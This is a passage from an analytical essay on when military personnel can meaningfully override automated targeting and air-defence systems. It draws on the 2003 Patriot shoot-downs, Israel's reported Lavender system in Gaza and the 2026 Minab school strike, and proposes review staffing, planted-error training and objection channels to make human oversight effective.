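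The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators "trained to trust the system's software", and noted that such a design suits a heavy missile attack. Iraq mounted no such attack; Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that air-defence units lacked a shared picture of the airspace.

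Those numbers strongly affect how far an operator should trust a label. Suppose the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would have given about four false missile warnings, against nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been false. A crew trained for a sky full of enemy missiles would have expected almost no false warnings. The software could perform exactly as it had in testing and still deserve much less trust in Iraq, because nearly everything in the air was friendly.

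John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the Army and returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He identified two main human causes. The Army had automated control of the battery without thinking carefully about what the operators would still do, and it had trained them in fixed drills instead of teaching them to judge an unclear air picture. Hawley also recounts that tests had revealed misclassified tracks years before the war and that the Army did little about them. He doubts that anyone can watch an automated system for hours with nothing to do and then take over competently in the last minute.

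The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different failure. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a battery saw what looked like a ballistic missile and its headquarters told it to ready its launchers. The order was meant as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, the computer could fire without a further command, and it did. The crew had the authority to hold fire, and headquarters apparently thought they were still doing so. Neither kept in mind that automatic mode had already given the computer the decision to fire.

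The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly met only one of the five conditions, authority. They had about a minute to think, their training discouraged doubt, and they had no reliable information that the software lacked. It is unclear whether they would have been blamed for wrongly holding fire, but this would have mattered little because they expected to die if they made that mistake.

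### Lavender in Gaza, from 2023

The first case to involve modern AI is Lavender, a system Israel's armed forces used in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The main account is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. After intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, the army allowed officers to use the lists without examining the data behind each name.

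One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that each person was male would have caught few of them, because most of the people the software mistook for militants were presumably men too. In the decision rule's terms, the check produced evidence with an L of about 1 for almost every name.

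The reviews probably took 20 seconds because the procedure required only one simple check, which could be done in that time. Most discussion of the case concentrates on the 20 seconds, but time does not seem to have been the missing condition. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. The officers no doubt had other work, but a command that wanted five minutes for each target could have had 60 targets reviewed in five hours. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewer also had access to the underlying intelligence and a reason to read it.

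The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and of Israel's own rules. The military has not published the records that would settle the dispute, such as those showing how long the reviews lasted and how many names the analysts removed.

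Later reporting emphasized the role of commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin in The Washington Post, think it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted as part of Israel's rules of engagement. Their account usefully corrects the idea that a machine was running the war, but it does not rule out 20-second reviews. A commander can set the score above which a name becomes a target while a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name above it. Abraham's sources described both practices. They said that commanders pressed for more targets, that a lower threshold produced more of them, and that early in the war the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

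With no other evidence, a reviewer who is 90% sure of a name should reject it only if killing the wrong person is more than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. A commander who sets the threshold at 90% has made that judgment for every reviewer. An officer who rejects a name after finding that the man is a schoolteacher is overriding the software within the rules, but one who thinks 90% is too low a standard for killing anyone disagrees with the commander, and rejecting names one by one will not resolve that. If Abraham's sources are right, the reviewers had some authority over single names but too little information to use it, and their superiors made the most important decisions.

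### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to fetch them, and the second missile hit that room. It is not publicly known whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles after seeing the effect of the first.

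Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. The research group Airwars has the best-documented count. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* names 157 dead, 123 of them children, as a minimum and gives 168 as a maximum. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 dead in March, and members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited at least 175 in July. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars' maximum for all the dead is also 168, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children, but this is only a guess.

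American intelligence originally had good reason to list the building, which used to belong to the naval base next door. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed years before the war that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes by hand, and its automated replacement is years late. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon to say by 14 August what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards (Kaine, 2026).

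The analyst had the information, the skill and seven years, but no authority over the target list and no channel to anyone who had it. An observation that stays in a separate tool is not an override because it does not change the recommendation the next officer sees.

The commanders had the authority and, if CNN's sources are right, the alerts about old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two of those sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. As the sources describe them, the alerts concerned the age of the data and did not identify this building as a school.

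Such an alert is a reason to check the target again, and there was time because the school was a fixed site that nobody needed to hit within minutes. Semafor reported in March that reviewers would normally have examined such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they asked. American doctrine also includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

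The New Arab reported that analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began. Even if that is true, they may have been able to check more of it. If comparing two photographs took half an hour for each site, 50 analysts could have covered 1,000 sites in ten hours. The images of this site would have shown a new wall, a separate entrance and a playground, so many analysts would probably have questioned it.

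If the reports are accurate, the people in charge at Minab did override a computer, by setting aside a correct warning and going ahead. That makes Minab more like the Vincennes than the Patriot shoot-downs. Human control of the decision protects civilians only if the human takes the machine's warnings at least as seriously as the targets it identifies.

#### Whether AI played a part

AI almost certainly did not create the error, because the building was labeled as military before the software existed. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error, and Semafor's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over the years. The sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed target that planners had chosen in advance. Just Security reported that officials also considered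 AI an unlikely cause.

AI could still have passed the error on, since Maven was by most accounts in heavy use on the first day. If it drew on the old database, it may have presented the building as a well-supported target with a weapon already matched to it. No public evidence shows whether it did so for this site. By late November, O'Connor (2026) had written in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that media reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Named databases and several sources support the first two explanations. The third has much less support, and O'Connor does not say what anyone relied on AI to do.

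The pace of the campaign is the most plausible link. If software lets a staff prepare 1,000 targets for one day, somebody ought to check all 1,000, but the number of people checking may not grow. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths have often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. Lawfare likewise blames the Defense Department's practice rather than AI itself.

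Better use of AI might have saved the school. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in a listing of Iranian businesses, so a program that compared each target with public maps and directories could have flagged it for human review. Somebody would still have had to act on the flag, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the flags they already had.

#### The unpublished investigation

AP (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence of an American strike almost immediately, although the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Within a week, staff completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. According to Cohen, Central Command never ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviews all available intelligence. One American official defended this, telling CNN that an independent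 investigation was meant to replace that review.

A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. Shalev records that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That conclusion depends on legal tests of intent and precaution. Sing Tao Daily's *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to hold its report until after the midterm elections. The elections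 took place on 3 November, and as of 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing.

Part of CNN's reporting bears on whether people who bring unwelcome findings are protected. In 2025 the DIA's assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's statement that they had "obliterated" the programme. The administration later dismissed the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse. CNN's sources think leaders avoided a full DIA review of Minab because they did not want a repeat. No evidence shows that this history influenced anyone who approved targets in February, but every intelligence officer working on Iran would have known about it.

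### What five selected cases can show

The table rates the position of the people who could have changed the outcome. The ratings are judgements made in hindsight, and those for Gaza and Minab depend on anonymous sources.

| Person or group | Authority | Information | Time | Skill | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrov | Present | Partial | Partial | Present | Weak |
| Captain of the Vincennes | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
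| Crew that hit the Tornado | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Lavender reviewers | Partial | Missing | Missing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Analyst who noticed the school | Missing | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Commanders who approved the Minab strike | Present | Partial | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly everyone who made a decision had the authority to decide differently, but none had full information. The one person who clearly had the crucial fact had no say over the strike. One such case is enough to refute the common assurance that a human with the final decision will catch a serious mistake. Petrov's case likewise refutes the claim that people under pressure always defer to machines.

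The five cases cannot show how often overriding a system, or deferring to it, is the right decision, because all five are famous for how they ended or what they nearly caused. Petrov is known because he was right, and an officer who dismissed a genuine warning on the same reasoning would be remembered very differently. Successful deference also goes unnoticed. Patriot crews trusted their software when it detected real Iraqi missiles in 2003, but nobody cites those engagements as examples of human judgement.

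The cases also cannot prove that a missing condition caused a bad outcome. That would require comparing them with similar decisions that turned out well, many of which were probably made with just as little time and information. Even in this small group, the conditions do not determine the result. Petrov overrode the system despite weak protection, while the captain of the Vincennes made a fatal mistake under rather similar conditions.

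The cases also support conflicting conclusions about whether to trust machines more or less. The crew that shot down the Tornado should have doubted its software, while the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to read its data more carefully. An armed force that based its policy on the case it remembered best could easily make the opposite error more common.

Minab could eventually provide better evidence than the other cases. The alerts about old data apparently covered many sites, and the military has since struck or re-examined a large number of them. If the Pentagon published how many targets carried an alert, how many of those its staff checked, and how many proved wrong, outsiders could estimate for the first time how much harm bypassing the warnings caused.

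## Organisational measures that make override practical

An armed force can supply most of what the officers in these cases lacked, but doing so takes staff and time and sometimes means losing targets. Few researchers have tested such measures in a military headquarters, so much of the evidence comes from airports, hospitals and airline cockpits.

### Written authority

Officers will not use authority they do not know they have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts this first among its principles for designing oversight, and Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation must assign oversight to particular people because oversight does not arise by itself. Confusion over who was responsible for the decision to fire also contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

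A commander can settle such questions in a one-page annex to the operation order. An invented brigade's annex might look like this:

| Recommendation | Normal rule | If communications fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply route for one company | The company commander may reject it alone | The same |
| Route tied to a timed river crossing | The company commander may pause, but needs brigade's agreement to reject it | The company commander applies the tests for disciplined initiative |
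| Strike on a building | Any reviewer may hold it, and two officers must approve it | No strike, except in self-defence |
| Strike on a mobile launcher | The duty officer may approve or reject it alone | The duty officer decides, using only images less than 15 minutes old |

Two officers must approve a strike on a building, but one reviewer can hold it. This follows the existing principle that an officer normally needs no permission to withhold force. The last column matters because old recommendations stay on the screen, unchanged in appearance, after a link fails. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), which discusses AI advice to governments on whether to go to war, also recommends emergency plans for a system that has to shut down.

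A second opinion is worth the delay only if the second officer knows or asks something different. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a useful division of labour in British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser adds much more than a second lawyer reading the same file would, because the policy adviser can object to a lawful strike that would, for example, lose the force the cooperation of a local community.

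A list of permissions can conflict with mission command, because officers may treat it as the full extent of their authority and fail to act when a case is not on it. A default rule helps, such as allowing any officer to hold any strike that the annex does not mention. Someone must also update the annex whenever the commander's intent or the software changes. No experiment has compared units with and without such a document, so the case for it rests on accidents in which people misunderstood who was deciding.

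### Time and staff

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, or 14,400 minutes in total. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, they have 14.4 minutes for each. If it makes 3,000, they have 4.8 minutes, and the command would need 60 reviewers to restore the original time.

Even these figures are generous, because nobody reviews well for 12 hours. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. It also reports that little is known about how performance changes over longer sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. The first drop was about 2%, but the decline then accelerated. Reviewing targets is more varied work than inspecting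 baggage, so the ten-minute figure may not apply. If reviewers spent half of each shift away from the screen, they would have 7.2 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations, or 2.4 minutes for each of 3,000.

Recommendations also arrive unevenly. At 14.4 minutes each, the 20 reviewers get through about 83 an hour. If a satellite pass produces 300 new recommendations at once, the last will wait more than three and a half hours unless the reviewers hurry. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. All three conditions apply to a targeting cell with a backlog at the end of a shift.

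The published pace of strikes in the Iran war leaves more time for review than it seems to. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that the military struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours with help from Maven and a version of the chatbot Grok. The hypothetical cell of 20 would have had almost 29 minutes for each of those targets, minus the time needed to review recommendations that nobody acted on. If a force's reviewers get only seconds for each target at that pace, it has assigned too few reviewers.

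According to Just Security, the military AI bills before Congress do not specify how much time, information and independence reviewers need. A commander can set a minimum review time for each kind of recommendation and limit how many enter the queue when staff cannot meet it. Without the limit, staff will cut reviews short as soon as they get busy.

Trained reviewers are scarce, and 40 more of them would have to leave other jobs. Extra time also doesn't help reviewers who have no information to check, as was reportedly the case with Lavender.

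### What the screen shows

The most useful additions to a screen are facts an officer can act on, such as the date of each image, the source of each database entry, when somebody last checked it, and how often similar labels have proved right in the present weather. A three-year-old date beside the word "warehouse" would give the lieutenant who half-remembers a clinic a good reason to call the patrol. The screen should also show when two apparently separate reports come from the same record, so that nobody counts it twice. If reading this took 30 seconds per recommendation, 1,000 recommendations would take 500 minutes, or about 3.5% of the cell's time.

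Explanations of how a model reached its answer are a less dependable remedy. In the 16 experimental conditions with explanations in the datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, the explanations had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, warn that explanations of object detection often get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an officer needs them most. Chatbots can also encourage people to defer to them, because developers optimise many language models for user engagement, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026).

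A more demanding measure is to ask for the officer's own judgement before showing the system's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares screens that lead with a recommendation and screens that present hypotheses for the user to weigh. With the hypothesis screens, people demanded about as much evidence before deciding as they did without AI. Recommendations changed how much evidence they demanded, which a test of accuracy alone would have missed. Two groups of reviewers could therefore be equally accurate even if one approved strikes much more readily.

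People who commit to an answer first can become stubborn, though. In the civilian tasks that *Beyond AI advice* covers, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. A second person, judging independently, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but with the first person in only 47% of those where the AI was wrong.

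Whether a headquarters should use a second person as a tie-breaker depends on how it weighs accepting a wrong AI answer against rejecting a correct one. Out of 1,000 cases, the first person disagreed with the AI in about 210 where it was right and about 130 where it was wrong. The published rates imply that the tie-breaker accepted 78 more of the correct answers but also 43 more of the wrong ones. If all of these had been recommended strikes, the tie-breaker would have been the better arrangement only if a wrongful strike was less than about 1.8 times as bad as a missed one. That threshold would be higher for a more accurate system.

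When civilians are nearby, a disagreement should put the strike on hold while someone gets new information, rather than go to a vote. In less dangerous cases a tie-breaker is useful, and a headquarters can save its most experienced officers for that role. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Second reviews at that rate would cut the time the hypothetical cell has for each review from 14.4 minutes to between 9.7 and 11.8 minutes.

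### Training with planted errors

Staff need to know where a system fails, and this knowledge goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Security approval has routinely taken three to six months, so the real pace may be slower. An analyst who has learned that one model confuses tanker trucks with launchers may find that its replacement confuses launchers with cranes. Each new model should come with a page of known failures and a dozen practice cases that staff could work through in about an hour.

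Knowing how a system fails does not keep people looking for those failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research in which people caught fewer errors with an automated system, even an unreliable one, than when working by hand.

Real bombs are so rare that airport screeners would hardly ever see one, or learn how well they were doing, without a well-tested method called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1–4% of the bags a screener sees. It records whether the screener notices and, if they raise the alarm, tells them the threat was planted.

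In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They also analysed nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted threats did better in the covert tests, so the scores measured a real skill. The study does not show that planting images improves the skill, because it has no comparison group of screeners who worked without them.

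A targeting cell would plant bad recommendations, such as a decoy labelled as a launcher or a clinic that an old record lists as a store. A test plan by Maguire and Dunn, written for American aviation regulators, covers a closer parallel, the CTX 5000 scanner for checked baggage. The scanner raises an alarm on its own, and a person then has to separate harmless bags from real threats. The plan gives no results.

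One difficulty is making planted targets realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), professional screeners judged that 34% of planted images contained visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag. Screeners who learn to spot bad fakes may score well and still miss a bomb. Planted targets therefore need to resemble real ones closely, and old errors from the force's own records are probably the best source.

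Safety is the more serious difficulty, because a planted target that nobody notices could lead to an air strike, whereas a fake bomb missed in a suitcase does no harm. A force should start by planting targets in exercises, and move to live operations only if a separate mechanism stops every planted target before it can become an order, whatever the reviewers do.

Officers also need practice without the system. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that automation in aviation can lead people to cross-check information less often. A day of planning river crossings on paper maps costs little, but current American policy discourages it, because Hegseth's January memorandum subjects exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems to a funding review. A unit could satisfy both aims by planning a crossing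 by hand in the morning and with the software in the afternoon, which would also let it compare the two plans.

### Objections that stay with the target

An objection has to reach the person who decides and stay on record after the analyst who raised it goes off shift. The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the target database. It would be better for analysts to enter objections in the target record itself, so that each one appears on every later screen, at every echelon, until a named officer closes it and gives a reason. The analyst who raised it would be told of the decision and could appeal one level higher.

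Such a channel can carry too many irrelevant warnings. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts, often because the alerts did not apply to the patient. Commanders who see a warning on every second target will likewise learn to dismiss them.

One remedy is to separate comments from holds. Anyone could attach a comment, and it would stay in the record permanently. A hold would stop the strike, but it would need a specific reason, such as "patrol reported a clinic here on Tuesday", and a named officer would have to check it within a day or two. Officers could then stop a strike quickly without leaving hundreds of forgotten holds behind. Reviewers would need time set aside for checking holds. If nobody has checked a hold by the deadline, the target should come off the strike list. If it returned to the list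 instead, a busy staff could defeat every objection by waiting.

Central records of failures would be less useful than they could be, because they might omit cases where a person ignored a warning but no machine malfunctioned. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would create a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI. Just Security points out that few of the military AI proposals require anyone to report failures in how people and machines work together. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for after-action reports on where AI worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Those boards would also need to examine overrides, including the ones that let a real launcher escape.

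### Protection for people who turn out to be wrong

Airlines have spent more than forty years trying to get junior crew to challenge their captains. In 1977 a KLM captain began taking off in fog at Tenerife while another airliner was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, the captain said it had, and 583 people died in the collision. After this and other accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which teaches junior crew to voice concerns plainly and captains to invite them. United Airlines started the first comprehensive programme in 1981.

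In 1994 the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents in which crew errors played a part, and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge another member's errors in 31 of them. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. The evidence that training solves this problem is weaker. Reviews by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that the training changed attitudes and improved behaviour in simulators, but could not establish that it prevented accidents, which are too rare to compare easily.

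Airlines have learned that promising not to penalise crews for abandoning a landing and going round again is not enough to make them do it. Many airlines make this promise, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews went round in only about 3% of the approaches that failed to meet the criteria for a stable landing. Most of the landings they continued ended safely, which probably taught them that continuing was fine. An officer who approves a doubtful target and hears nothing more about it likewise learns that approving such targets is fine.

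Reporting to an outsider seems to work better. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. An armed force could likewise send disputed overrides to a body outside the officer's chain of command, so the commander who lost the launcher would have no say in the result.

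The rule has to protect reasoned approvals as well as reasoned overrides. In the earlier example, officers received three times as much blame for wrong rejections as for wrong approvals, so self-protective officers rejected a recommendation only if it was more than 75% likely to be wrong. Halving the blame for wrong rejections lowers that threshold to 60%. But if the force abolishes that blame completely and still punishes wrong approvals, the threshold falls to zero, and the officer's safest course is to reject everything. Under this rule, officers would still answer for acting without a reason, lying about their reasons or exceeding their authority.

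This shelters poor officers to some extent, because anyone can write down a plausible reason. A force can still retrain or move an officer who shows poor judgement over many cases, without punishing one honest mistake. Informal penalties are harder to prevent. Appraisers won't write that a captain rejected a good target, but they may call the captain indecisive or praise a rival for the number of targets processed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns specifically against letting an override count against someone's career under a measure of throughput.

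The comparison with airlines also has limits. A first officer sits beside the captain and would die in the same crash, whereas a lieutenant may be objecting by text message to a general 500 miles away. The captain also has good reason to want the warning, but a general who has promised 1,000 targets by morning may not.

### Measuring whether overrides work

Commanders will want to quantify how well these measures are working, and the override rate is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommended strikes, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 100.

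| | Unit A | Unit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 55 | 95 |
| Wrongful strikes that go ahead | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Unit B rejects 10% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, which is no better than rejecting at random. Unit A rejects 90% of the wrong ones and about 6% of the right ones, so its rejections are good evidence that a recommendation is wrong. They have an L of about 15.5 in the decision rule for overrides.

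Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as reading radar screens, separately measures how well people distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones (d′) and how much evidence they require before rejecting one (c). The override rate combines the two. To calculate d′, an analyst converts the rejection rates for wrong and right recommendations into standard scores, assuming a bell curve, and subtracts the second score from the first. Unit A's d′ is about 2.9 and Unit B's is zero. *Beyond AI advice* applies the same method to people who follow or reject AI advice.

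A commander can use the distinction between d′ and c to decide what to fix. Ordering Unit B to be more sceptical would change only c. If it rejected 90% of all recommendations, it would catch 45 errors, as Unit A does, but it would also reject 855 good targets. Unit B needs better information or training. A unit with a high d′ that still approves too many bad strikes may only need to hear that it can reject more.

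To calculate any of this, the force has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the quickest way to find out is to plant errors. At the airport study's rate of 2.9%, a cell that handles 1,000 recommendations a day would receive 29 planted errors. A commander could tell Unit A from Unit B within a day, and reviewing the planted errors would take about 3% of the reviewers' time.

Scoring individuals takes much longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for anyone. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted images and reaching 0.9 about 390. A reviewer who handles 50 recommendations a day would see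 one or two planted errors, and so would need about 70 shifts to reach 0.7 and about 270 to reach 0.9. By then the Pentagon might have replaced the model several times. Armed forces should therefore use these scores to judge cells and training programmes, and be very reluctant to use them in promotions.

Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, the force has to re-examine real decisions using better information than the reviewers had. If an independent team examined 100 randomly chosen strikes from the 900 that each unit approved, it would have a 55% chance of finding no errors in Unit A's sample but less than a 1% chance of finding none in Unit B's. At an hour per strike, each sample would take 100 hours to check.

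The team should also examine rejected targets. This is harder because a strike produces damage reports, whereas nobody may look again at a building that the force left alone. Unless someone does, the force will learn about its wrongful strikes but not its needless rejections, and it will conclude that more rejection is always better. The outcome of a plan does not settle whether the advice was sound, so reviewers can judge the officer's reasons at the time but cannot calculate a d′.

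### The cost in speed

Defenders of fast targeting object that these measures slow the force down. Hegseth argued in a January memorandum that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In April he told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). The usual argument starts from John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that finishes first has the advantage. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this argument is serious. Developers are still shortening the cycle, including with a product that Tucker (2026) reports on in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

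*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports more moderate views from retired commanders. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to select targets because he recalls the command collecting far more intelligence than its analysts could process. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, thinks the important question is whether AI supports the process or controls it. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, warned that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to take people out of the decision.

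Critics doubt that people can keep up with AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says that errors become harder to catch as connected systems run faster. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, and notes concern that such a pace leaves too little time for the precautions the law requires. Summers agrees that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it and to decide which judgements stay human before fully integrating the systems.

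The two sides partly mean different things by speed. A 14-minute review delays each strike by at least 14 minutes, but with enough reviewers working in parallel, it does not reduce the number of targets a force can strike in a day. The delay matters greatly for a launcher that is about to move, but hardly at all for a building, which staff can review months before a war. Boyd's cycle is a good argument for quick decisions about moving targets, but most of the worst risk to civilians from old records concerns fixed ones.

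This suggests sorting recommendations by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. Annett and Giordano propose something similar, with deeper human involvement in high-risk cases and more autonomy where time is short. The invented cell of 20 could handle 3,000 recommendations a day as follows:

| Kind of recommendation | Number | Minutes for each | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
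| Easily reversed, such as a drone's flight path | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 |
| Strikes on military vehicles far from civilians | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Strikes on buildings or near civilians | 150 | 45 | 6,750 |

The total is 13,650 minutes, within the 14,400 available. Dividing the time equally would have given each recommendation 4.8 minutes, which is far too little for a building and more than necessary for a flight path.

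When a missile appears to be heading for a ship, the crew has no time for review, and wrongly firing or holding fire may kill hundreds of people. The force therefore has to prepare beforehand by setting limits on what the system may engage, practising with ambiguous tracks, and changing those limits when nearly everything in the air is friendly, as in Iraq in 2003.

The sorting can also go wrong. If the software relies on an old database to decide which strikes are near civilians, it will put a school listed there as a naval building in the fast group. The cell could use its remaining 750 minutes to recheck 75 randomly chosen recommendations from the two faster groups, for ten minutes each. Over time, that would show how often the sorting fails, but any particular mistake would have less than a 3% chance of being in the day's sample. The rule for the slow group should therefore depend on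 something a reviewer can see in a recent image, such as whether the target is a building, and not on its label in the database.
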